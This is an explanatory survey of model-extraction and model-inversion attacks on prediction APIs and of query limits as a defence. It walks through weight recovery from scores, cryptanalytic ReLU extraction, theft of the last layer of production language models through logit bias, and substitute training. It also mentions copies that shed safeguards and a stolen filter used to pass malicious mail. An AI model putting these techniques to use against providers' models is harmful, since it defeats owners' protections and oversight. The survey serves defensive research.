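# Model inversion and model stealing through prediction interfaces, and limits on queries as a defence

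## What a prediction interface reveals

Companies that build machine-learning models often keep them on their own servers and sell access through a prediction interface (an application programming interface, or API), a service that accepts an input and returns the model's output. An input and its output together are called a query or, with a chat model, an exchange. The provider attributes every query to a client, meaning an account or an access key. One person can hold several accounts, and a whole firm can share one.

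A prediction interface hides the model's inner workings, but its outputs are enough for two kinds of attack. In model stealing, or model extraction, an attacker collects answers from the deployed model (the target model) and uses them to build a copy (the substitute model). In model inversion, an attacker uses the outputs to reconstruct training data, or typical or sensitive features of it. How well either attack works depends a good deal on how much information each answer contains.

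### One query at several levels of detail

Suppose a hospital group trains a classifier on its own patients' records and sells access to outside clinics. A clinic sends in a record (age, blood pressure, cholesterol, whether the patient smokes) and the model sorts the patient into low, medium or high risk of heart disease. For one 58-year-old smoker the interface returns:

low 0.07, medium 0.62, high 0.31

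Confidence scores are the probabilities that a classifier assigns to each possible label. An interface with label-only access returns just the label, such as "medium".

The clinic may have little need for the scores, but they are useful to an attacker. If an attacker resends the same record with "smoker" changed to "non-smoker", the scores might move to 0.15, 0.68 and 0.17 while the label stays "medium". Comparing the two sets of scores shows in which direction and by how much smoking changes the result for this patient. If the interface returned only labels, the attacker would learn only that the effect was too small to change the category, and would have to search for records where the label does change. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, the paper that set out the modern form of the attack, found that stealing still worked without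 scores but could need up to 100 times as many queries.

There are steps in between. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list five levels of access: the top label alone, the top label with its score, the scores of the few most likely labels, the scores of all labels, and the logits. Logits are the raw numbers $z_i$ that a classifier turns into probabilities by the formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. (The conversion loses a little information, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

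A language model works the same way, but with a much larger set of labels. It writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, each time computing a probability for every token that could come next. Some interfaces report some of these probabilities, while others return only the finished text. Text-only access is the counterpart of label-only access, but it reveals far more. One label out of three carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, whereas a worked answer to a mathematics problem contains hundreds of successive choices and also shows how to solve the problem. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who sees only the returned text, without parameters or token probabilities, and trains a smaller model on it.

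### What each attacker is after

The model thief wants the function. A rival firm might want a heart-risk model without the years of collecting records. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, write the procedure down in general form. The attacker chooses inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, records the target model's outputs $M(x_i)$, and trains a substitute $M'$ to make the total discrepancy

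$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(M'(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

as small as possible, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two outputs are. The number of queries $N$ has to stay within a query budget $B$. This is ordinary supervised training, except that the target model does the labelling that a human expert would otherwise do.

It is also distillation, the standard technique of training one model on another's outputs. Developers often use it on their own models, typically to get a small, cheap model that imitates a large one. Distillation becomes model stealing when the owner of the imitated model has not agreed to it. Three US security agencies recognised distillation as a legitimate and useful technique even in their September 2026 advisory against Chinese AI companies, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

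Model inversion targets the data, and *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (Mehnaz, Li and Bertino, 2020) distinguishes two types. In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and wants the missing entry. Someone who knows a patient's age, blood pressure and true risk category might submit the record to the model with "smoker" and then with "non-smoker" to see which version better fits the known category. In typical instance reconstruction, the attacker starts from a label and searches for an input that represents it. If the labels are people, as in a face-recognition model, the result can resemble somebody's face. If the label is "high risk", the result is something like a composite high-risk patient, which probably exposes nobody in particular. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, accordingly describes model inversion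 as recovering class representatives rather than the training records themselves.

Attribute inference also needs a baseline. If 80% of the patients are non-smokers, guessing "non-smoker" every time is right 80% of the time without querying the model. As Mehnaz and colleagues argue, the model leaks information only to the extent that access to it makes guesses more accurate than this baseline.

The terms are less clearly separated for language models, which can memorise passages of their training text and reproduce them. Zhao and colleagues count recovering such passages as a form of model extraction, but it belongs more naturally with inversion because the attacker obtains data rather than a working model.

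Two related attacks have different aims. In membership inference, the attacker only tries to find out whether a given record was in the training data, which can be damaging enough if the data come from a study of a rare disease. In theft of the weights file, the attacker takes the model's stored parameters by ordinary hacking and needs no queries.

### What the attacker starts with

Two attacks on the same interface can differ greatly in what the attacker already has. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker 1.3 million public photographs, with the labels removed, to use against an image classifier trained on a billion proprietary ones. It is fair to assume an attacker can get similar data for photographs, but much less so for the heart-risk model, because a rival without patient records would have to invent plausible ones. An attacker may also know the type of network, or that the owner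 adapted a public model.

What the attacker already knows matters even more for inversion. One earlier attack that Mehnaz and colleagues analyse requires every other attribute of the targeted person, the person's true label, the overall frequency of each attribute value, and a table of how often the model confuses one label with another. One of their own attacks doesn't need the frequencies or the table, but requires a separate dataset from the same population. Papers describe both attacks as "black-box", so readers can't infer from the term how much an attacker must already know.

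Liu and colleagues compare copies of a language model made with query budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, keeping the models and test conditions fixed. Without these controls, one attack can look better than another only because it had more queries or an easier target.

### Three standards for a copy

Whether an attack has succeeded depends on what the copy is for. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals.

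Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity, or agreement, is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target model, right or wrong. Functional equivalence means that the copy $M'$ and the target $M$ give the same output, $M'(x) = M(x)$, on every possible input $x$, including inputs no customer would send.

In a hypothetical test, a target model assigns the correct risk category to 90 of 100 patients. Copy A repeats 8 of the target's 10 mistakes, corrects the other 2, and makes 1 new mistake. Copy B repeats 2 of the target's mistakes, corrects the other 8, and makes 3 new ones.

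| Model | Correct out of 100 (accuracy) | Same answer as the target (fidelity) |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 90 | 100 |
| Copy A | 91 | 97 |
| Copy B | 95 | 89 |

Copy B is a better medical tool than copy A, and even than the target, but it replicates the target less closely than A does. A firm that wants to sell risk predictions would choose B, but someone who wants to find out where the hospital group's model goes wrong would choose A, because B has lost most of that information.

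Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. In an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues on small pictures of clothing, copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images but on only 60.2% of random noise. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test inputs.

An attacker who sees only a model's answers can at best build a functionally equivalent copy. The answers don't determine the exact weights, because different sets of weights can produce identical behaviour. In a common type of network, for example, doubling everything that goes into a neuron and halving everything that comes out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Researchers studying language models mostly use the looser standards. Liu and colleagues report a copy's capability (how well it does on held-out tasks) separately from its fidelity to the target, and attacks rank differently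 on the two measures.

### Why owners care, and why they think of a limit first

The most obvious reason model stealing matters is money. Jagielski and colleagues cite a 2019 figure of $61,000 for one training run of a 340-million-parameter model, and point out that finding a good design often costs more than the run. Collecting the data adds to the cost. A provider that recovers these costs by charging per query loses income once a customer has a copy and stops querying.

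A copy also makes other attacks on privacy and security easier, since its holder can examine it without limit and out of the provider's sight. Tramèr and colleagues found that stealing a face-recognition model and then inverting the copy took about a twentieth of the queries needed to reconstruct all 40 faces through the interface. In a 2019 case recorded in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, researchers built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and learned from it how to write malicious messages that the live filter let through.

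Owners of language models also cite the loss of safeguards. A provider can refuse requests, monitor accounts and close them, but it can't do this for a copy running on somebody else's machines. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios made a related point when he said that distillation campaigns can strip away guardrails, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. A copy does not always lose the caution trained into the original model. *Let Them Steal* (2026) cites an extraction method from 2024 that preserved the target's safety properties along with its capabilities, though the copy's owner might later remove those safety properties.

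All these attacks except the break-in use queries, usually many of them, and any one query may look like something a clinic would send. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) bases detection on the fact that a suspicious signal can be weak in a single query but build up over a stretch of traffic. The obvious response is to count queries, which a provider that charges per query already does. A query limit (a cap on how many queries one client may send, per day or in total) requires no theory of what an attack looks like. MITRE's list of countermeasures, reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, includes limiting both the total number and the rate of a user's queries. NIST also lists the measure, but warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around it. Because the cap applies to each client separately, an attacker who controls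 many clients can have a query budget $B$ larger than the cap.

### What theory, experiments and provider reports can show

Evidence about model inversion and model stealing comes from mathematical results, laboratory experiments and companies that say they have been attacked in these ways, and each is useful for different questions.

Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks cannot be copied exactly without an exponentially large number of queries. By contrast, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and Moitra that an attacker can learn any "low-rank" language model, one with a particular simple mathematical structure, in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time. Each result holds for every model that meets its assumptions, but the two concern different classes of model, so they don't conflict. A provider can't work out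 from either one how many queries its own product would withstand.

Laboratory experiments can measure how closely a copy matches its target because the researchers have access to both. Tramèr and colleagues ran their attacks against the real services of Amazon and BigML, but the target models were ones they had trained in their own accounts. Liu and colleagues use openly available models as stand-ins for commercial ones. Such work is good evidence that a method can produce a copy of a certain quality under stated conditions, but weaker evidence of how likely an outsider is to succeed against a provider that is watching for attacks.

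Reports from deployed services are the only evidence that anyone does this outside a laboratory. In their advisory, US agencies allege that six Chinese companies took billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions, according to MeriTalk. A provider sees the queries but normally not the substitute model, so it can describe the scale of a campaign much better than its success. It also has a commercial interest in what it reports, and the accused may dispute it. The Chinese embassy called the White House's earlier accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

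MITRE grades the techniques in its catalogue on a similar basis. Its *Updates* (2025) define "Feasible" as shown to work in research, "Demonstrated" as effective in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" as used by an attacker in a real incident. The 2026 catalogue rates model extraction as Realized, but model inversion and membership inference only as Feasible. These grades reflect evidence of use, not harm. They may also somewhat understate the use of inversion, because an attacker can keep a reconstructed record without anyone noticing, whereas a stolen model can turn up as a rival product.

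## Theory and demonstrations of exact copying

Researchers were asking how many answers are needed to identify a hidden function long before anyone sold predictions online. In the version that learning theorists have studied since the 1980s, a learner can pick any input and ask whether it belongs to a hidden category, and must work out the category from the replies. Such a question, called a membership query, is equivalent to querying a two-class model that returns only labels. A typical theorem gives a number of queries sufficient to identify any function of a certain kind.

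### Linear models

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek applied this way of thinking to spam filters in 2005. Their target was the linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and returns "positive" if the total is above zero. A toy heart-risk model might have two inputs, cholesterol $x_1$ and exercise $x_2$, both scaled so that zero is the average, and compute

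$$2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5.$$

An average patient has a total of 0.5 and gets the label "at risk", while a patient with average cholesterol and $x_2 = 1$ has a total of −0.5 and doesn't. The label flips somewhere between the two. An attacker who keeps testing the midpoint halves the gap each time, so ten queries locate the flip (at $x_2 = 0.5$) to within a thousandth. A similar search along the other input finds a flip at $x_1 = -0.25$, and the straight line through these two points separates the two labels. The attacker needs roughly one search per input. The attacker can't learn the scale of the weights from labels, since 4, −2 and 1 would give every patient the same label as 2, −1 and 0.5, but a copy can give the right labels without it.

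Confidence scores make the search unnecessary. Logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, turns the same kind of total into a probability $p$. With $w$ for the list of weights and $b$ for the constant,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+b.$$

The quantity $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds, and anyone who receives $p$ can compute it. As Tramèr and colleagues observed, every answer therefore supplies a linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with $d$ inputs has $d$ weights and one constant, so $d+1$ queries are enough, provided that no equation follows from the others. For the toy model that means three:

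| Query $(x_1, x_2)$ | Score returned | Log-odds | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | $b = 0.498$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | $w_1 = 2.498 - 0.498 = 2.000$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | $w_2 = -0.498 - 0.498 = -0.996$ |

The copy has −0.996 where the original has −1 because the scores are given to only three decimals. The difference hardly matters here, since both models return 0.818 for a patient at (1, 1), a point the attacker never submitted.

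On real two-class datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries depends only on the number of inputs the model takes, so a model trained on a million records takes no more queries to copy than one with the same number of inputs trained on a thousand. An attacker can also choose all the queries in advance and send them as one batch.

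With more than two classes the equations are no longer linear, but each answer supplies one equation per class, and standard optimisation software can solve them. A five-class model with 530 unknowns took 530 queries to copy perfectly. A copy of a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns reached 99.96% agreement with the original on test data after 11,125 queries. The method is not guaranteed to work for networks, because the software can stop at a wrong solution that fits the answers fairly well.

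Kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model, makes predictions by comparing each input with some of its training records, which it stores. Those records are among the unknowns in the equations for copying the model, so an exact copy exposes training data. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model around 20 images of handwritten digits, solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns, and recovered recognisable versions of the images.

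When the interface returned only labels, Lowd and Meek's search took about 2,050 queries on average for the two-class models, 50 times as many as solving equations took. A copy trained on labels near the estimated boundary agreed with the original model over 99% of the time after 827 queries, though such a copy is only approximate.

### Decision trees, and the tests on BigML and Amazon

A decision tree classifies a record through a series of tests, such as whether the loan is above a certain size or the applicant owns a home, rather than with an equation that an attacker could solve. The tests lead to a leaf, which has its own label and confidence score. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf. Two leaves may both have the label "good credit", but if one returns 0.871 and the other 0.902, an attacker can tell them apart. By changing one input at a time and watching for a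 new score, the attacker finds out which tests lie on the path to each leaf.

BigML, a company that let customers charge others for predictions from their trees, made this easier by accepting incomplete records. If a value was missing, the tree stopped at the test that needed it and returned the answer stored there, so an attacker could read the tree from the top down. For a tax-data tree with 318 leaves, this reduced the queries needed from 101,057 to 29,609. The top-down method also helped when leaves shared tags. A tree built from a survey on how Americans like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct tags. The top-down method reproduced all of its test answers, compared with 92.45% for the method that used only complete records.

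The team then ran the attacks over the internet against its own models on BigML and Amazon. Every copy in this table matched its target on all tested inputs.

| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigML | Credit-rating tree, 26 leaves | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Steak-survey tree, 193 leaves | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
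| Amazon | Logistic regression, personal income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |

Tramèr and colleagues spent most of that time waiting for replies, which took about half a second each on BigML and a tenth of a second on Amazon. The two Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. For the income model, they first had to work out how Amazon converted the inputs, since by default it sorted numbers into bins whose edges came from the training data. They found the edges by searching for values at which the output jumped. This also gave them some information about the distribution of the private data.

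These results are strong for the models concerned and were obtained on real commercial interfaces, although the researchers knew from the services or their documentation roughly what type of model to expect. Logistic regressions and trees are also the models a small firm is likely to use for a risk score.

### Neural networks and their bends

Training a copy of a neural network on the original's answers does not normally make the copy exact. Even when Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier with the target's random starting point and data order, agreement on test images peaked at 93.7%, because the graphics processors still introduced small random differences. They made an exact copy by calculating the weights directly, with a method that depends on the network having a particular building block.

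That block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit in a ReLU network applies this function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Along any straight line through the input space, the network's output therefore consists of straight segments, and it bends only where some unit's sum passes through zero and the unit switches on or off.

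The bends reveal the weights. Suppose that one unit computes $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)$ and that the next layer multiplies the result by 3. At a point $x$ where this unit is just switching, the attacker compares the output $f$ at $x$ with the outputs a small step $\epsilon$ to either side, in some direction $\Delta = (\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$:

$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon\Delta) + f(x-\epsilon\Delta) - 2f(x)}{\epsilon} = 3\,\lvert 2\Delta_1 - \Delta_2\rvert.$$

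All other units stay on or stay off, so their contributions are straight lines and cancel. A step along $x_1$ gives 6 and a step along $x_2$ gives 3, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. A step along both inputs gives 3, but would give 9 if the weights had the same sign, so their ratio is 2 to −1. The ratio is enough, since the next layer's weight can absorb the scale. The position of the bend then gives the constant, and a further test shows on which side of the bend the unit is switched on. Once the attacker has all the units of the first layer, they can find the last layer by solving linear equations.

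Jagielski and colleagues used this method to copy digit classifiers with a single hidden layer. Copying a network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. Copying one with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million, and that copy's labels differed from the original's on two images.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the approach to several hidden layers. They compared the task to breaking a cipher by feeding chosen messages to a machine with a secret key and working out the key from the results. Their attack recovers the first layer, subtracts its effect, then repeats the process on each later layer. They copied a network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries ($2^{21.5}$), and no output of the copy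 differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003 ($2^{-25}$). By the same measure, the earlier method's outputs were off by as much as 34 for a network of this size, so near-perfect agreement on labels can evidently hide large differences in the underlying numbers.

Few commercial interfaces would meet the conditions of the experiment. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assumed that the attacker knows the number and size of the network's layers, can submit any list of numbers as input, and receives the raw output at 64-bit precision. They also assumed that the network uses ReLUs or another piecewise linear activation function, and regarded only this assumption as essential.

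The 2020 method also struggled with depth. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating the Deep* that in practice it failed beyond the third layer, partly because it could mistake bends from deeper layers for bends of the layer under attack. A 2024 paper reported success on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, but its experiments assumed the sizes of the weights were known and recovered only their signs. After fixing several of the 2020 method's faults, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues recovered almost all the weights of eight-layer networks from queries alone. The layers were only eight units wide, and the larger network had about 25,000 parameters, nearly all of them in the first layer. The copies' outputs were within 0.04% of the originals' on 73% of the input space.

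Keeping the architecture secret may not help much. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) first guess that a layer has one unit, then raise the guess step by step. A wrong guess leaves traces in the calculation. When the guess is too high, for example, a run of zeros appears, and its length equals the error. They recovered the architecture and weights of a range of ReLU networks, again from raw outputs.

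### Exact recovery from labels alone

Commercial classifiers rarely return raw outputs, so attacks that use only labels are closer to practice. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave the first such attack that in theory achieves functional equivalence, and reported that a network with 100,000 parameters took several hours on a single processor core. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) described those demonstrations as limited to tiny networks with at most four neurons, and the running time as exponential. The running time and number of queries of their own attack are polynomial, meaning that both grow like a fixed power of the network's size.

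The attack uses the boundary between two labels, which an attacker can locate with the kind of search Lowd and Meek used. In a ReLU network this boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where a unit switches. As before, the bends carry information about the weights, but the attacker has to find each boundary point by trial, which takes far more queries than reading a numerical output.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes the proof that the attack is polynomial. The proof assumes that every unit is on about half the time, but the paper objects that some units in real networks never switch off and so never produce a bend. It proposes a way round this, but describes both its own attack and the original as entirely theoretical because they ignore the rounding errors that build up from layer to layer.

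Ito, Miura and Todo, who raised that objection, had a working demonstration within a year. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), they copied networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, using only the labels the networks returned. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies agreed with the targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figures aren't directly comparable with agreement on real images.

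The smaller networks took about 5 billion queries each and the larger ones about 106 billion. At Amazon's 2016 price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, those queries would cost roughly $530,000 and $10.6 million, for networks with about 14,000 parameters, small enough to train on a laptop. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up one of the computing steps by several orders of magnitude and extends the method to LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s. But Ito and colleagues report that nearly all the queries are used to find the bends, and they say this step still needs improvement.

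Deployed neural networks are much larger than the networks in this label-only demonstration. LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has more than four million times as many parameters.

### What a query bound guarantees

The experiments show that the methods worked on particular networks. Only a proof can cover a whole class, and the available proofs cover rather special classes or give very large query counts. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026), for example, proves an upper bound on the number of queries needed to recover any network in one restricted family, whose units compute powers instead of ReLUs. For a fixed number of layers $L$, the bound grows like a power of the layer width $r$, but the exponent grows roughly like $L^2$. With $r = 10$, the factor $r^{L^2}$ alone is a billion for three layers and $10^{36}$ for six. A cleverer method might need far fewer queries,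 so the theorem doesn't establish whether copying a deep network is practical.

For ReLU networks in general, no finite number of queries can guarantee an exact copy. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves this for any list of queries fixed in advance, with a simple construction. Three ReLUs can produce a function that is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike. The first starts an upward slope, the second turns it into an equally steep downward slope, and the third levels it off at zero, which gives

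$$\max(0,\ \epsilon - \lvert x-c\rvert).$$

The spike is centred at $c$ and extends a distance $\epsilon$ to either side. However many points the attacker tests, a narrow enough spike fits in a gap between them. Two networks with spikes in different gaps would return zero on every query and still be different functions. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because all the answers are zero.

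This is consistent with the successful experiments, since trained networks presumably have little of their behaviour in such spikes, and the attacks only need to achieve a small error or a high probability of success. But any guarantee for ReLU networks has to include an assumption about how well hidden the bends can be. Nobody has proved a practical query bound for a large language model. A method for ReLU networks wouldn't carry over directly, because language models take words instead of adjustable numbers as input, contain other kinds of component, and return outputs of limited precision.

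### The last layer of production language models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) avoided these obstacles by targeting only the model's last layer. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden state, where $h$ is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. In the original LLaMA models, $l$ is 32,000 and $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192.

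The outputs therefore vary in far fewer dimensions than they have entries. For example, a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 4 might have a last layer that turns a hidden state $(a, b)$ into the logits $(a,\ b,\ a+b,\ 2a-b)$. The hidden state (1, 0) gives (1, 0, 1, 2), and (0, 1) gives (0, 1, 1, −1). A third text with hidden state (3, 2) gives (3, 2, 5, 4), which is three times the first output plus twice the second. Every later output is also a weighted sum of the first two, so an attacker who sees only the outputs can conclude that the width is 2.

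The answers to $n$ queries form a matrix $Q = WH$, where $H$ contains the $n$ hidden states. The rank of $Q$, the number of independent directions among the answers, cannot exceed the width $h$ and normally reaches it once $n$ is large enough. Rounding slightly obscures the rank, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the strength of successive directions. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. Their estimate for the small version of GPT-2 was 757 instead of the official 768, and inspection confirmed that the model used only 757 dimensions.

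The same calculation recovers the last layer, except for one ambiguity. The answers determine the space of possible outputs but not the coordinates the model uses inside it, so the attacker obtains $WG$ for some unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$. An appendix to the paper shows that $G$ can in principle be narrowed down to a rotation or reflection. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that this is possible because the model normalises its hidden states to lie on a sphere. The logits therefore lie on an ellipsoid, whose shape reveals how the last layer stretches the sphere.

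No production interface known to the team returned all the logits. Several did report the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and also let customers raise or lower the chances of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. Together these settings were enough to reconstruct the full list, a few tokens at a time. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

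| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. To keep the weights secure, the researchers deleted the data from the layers they extracted and only estimated the cost of extracting the others. The attacks were cheap because each query was very short, but they took up to 2 million queries for the width of ada and up to 40 million for the width of each gpt-3.5 model. A cap on queries would have been a greater obstacle than the price.

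After the researchers reported the weakness, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests changes such as removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that combine it with reported probabilities. Blocking that combination makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not prevent it, because an attacker can still use logit bias alone to find how much bias each token needs to become the model's first choice.

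The stolen layer is a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, for example, it would hold about 131 million parameters, or 2%. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to continue to the layer below, because the operations in between are nonlinear and counting directions no longer works. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* looks one layer deeper. The recoverable hidden states can vary in fewer ways than the count of directions suggests, just as a coiled wire extends in three dimensions although a single number, the distance along it, locates any point on it. The smaller number reveals a narrow layer underneath, which would tell an attacker something about that layer's size but not its weights.

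## Laboratory experiments on training a copy from answers

Attackers can calculate exact weights only for small networks, so for larger ones they usually train an approximate copy on the target model's answers. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes this procedure as a loop. After a first round of queries and training, many attackers use the partly trained copy to choose or create further inputs, then repeat the process until the query budget runs out.

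Researchers test the copy for accuracy, fidelity or both, usually on inputs that neither model has seen. As with Jagielski and colleagues' clothing classifier, the result depends heavily on which inputs they use. Juuti and colleagues took a method that Tramèr and colleagues had developed and tested only on much smaller networks, and applied it to a digit classifier with 486,011 parameters. After 102,400 queries, the copy agreed with the target on random pixel patterns more often than any rival copy did, but its agreement score on real digits was 6.3%, worse than guessing.

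The attacker normally doesn't have the target's training data, so the main design question is where to get the inputs.

### Inputs grown from a few samples

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used a copy to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong but a person would still read them correctly. Such alterations are much easier to design with access to a model's weights, and they often fool other models trained for the same task.

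Researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically for its customers. The resulting model was right 94.97% of the time and returned only labels. To copy it, the researchers started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They trained a rough copy on MetaMind's labels for these, worked out which small change to each image would most affect the copy's answer, and asked MetaMind to label the changed images. They chose these changes to focus the queries where the answers vary. Each round doubled the collection, so the 100 drawings became 6,400 images after six rounds.

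The final copy correctly classified 67.0% of standard test digits, compared with 81.2% for a copy whose training started from 150 of the dataset's own test images. Copies trained on random noise learned nothing useful.

A copy too inaccurate to have commercial value can still help an attacker fool the original model, so its low accuracy is little reassurance to the owner. MetaMind's model misread 78.72% of the images altered using a copy that itself failed on a third of digits, and 84.24% of those altered using a better copy. On traffic signs, a copy with 60% accuracy produced adversarial examples about as effective as those from copies with 71%.

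Juuti and colleagues repeated the attack with more queries and developed stronger versions. Their attacker had ten real images per class, or 100 images for digits and 430 for traffic signs. The percentages measure the copy's agreement with the target on real test images, averaged so that rare signs count as much as common ones.

| Attack | Digits, 100 queries | Digits, 102,400 queries | Signs, 430 queries | Signs, 110,880 queries |
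|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' method | 40.0% | 95.1% | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Best new method | 82.9% | 97.9% | 32.0% | 62.5% |

Juuti and colleagues went from 40.0% to 82.9% with the same 100 answers by training the copy better, using part of the data to choose the training settings. Another 102,300 queries added 15 points. For an easy task like this one, a query limit would have to be extremely low to make any difference, and a limit that held back attackers in 2016 might not hold back later ones.

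Traffic sign models were harder to copy, and real photographs were far more useful than synthetic images. With 50 photographs per class, or 2,150 queries, the copy reached 47% agreement with the original. One of the new methods, starting from ten photographs per class, needed 110,880 queries to reach 47.6%.

The 16.9% for the older method is far below the 60% to 71% accuracy that Papernot and colleagues had reported on the same dataset. The two teams used different measures and different numbers of starting images, but the earlier test also had a flaw. The dataset contains up to 30 photographs of each physical sign, taken from different distances. Papernot and colleagues did not prevent photographs of the same sign from appearing in both the attacker's collection and the test set, so their copies could score well on signs they had been trained on. Juuti and colleagues prevented this overlap.

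### Photographs from elsewhere

An attacker may have no examples of the target's task. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) trained four image classifiers to recognise general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and grades of diabetic eye disease. Each classifier returned a score for every label. They queried each one with 60,000 photographs picked at random from large public collections and trained a copy on the scores. The copies were 81% to 96% as accurate as their targets.

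Only 1% of the bird classifier's 200 species appeared among the categories of ImageNet, one of the public collections. Yet a copy trained on the target's answers to ImageNet photographs identified 68.0% of test birds, compared with 76.5% for the target. Presumably the scores for an irrelevant photograph still reveal which colours and shapes the target associates with which species.

In the eye disease experiment, the copy's accuracy was 47.7% and the target's was 58.1%, a ratio of 0.82. That ratio makes the result look stronger than it is, because the test had five equally common grades and guessing would score 20%. The copy scored 27.7 points above guessing and the target 38.1, a ratio of 0.73.

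Both the targets and the copies started from networks already trained on ImageNet, so the copies could recognise edges, textures and objects before the first query. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that the attack did well in a re-test, *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), provided that both models had such a start. Juuti and colleagues, who trained all their networks from scratch, make the same point about this line of work. This limits how far the experiment's results apply to networks in general, but the condition is not unrealistic, since many developers build on public pre-trained networks.

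Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing photographs with a program that learned from the answers which categories were informative. The bird copy reached 68.3% with 10,000 queries instead of 60,000 when the pool included the target's own training images, but the gain was mostly marginal with only outside photographs.

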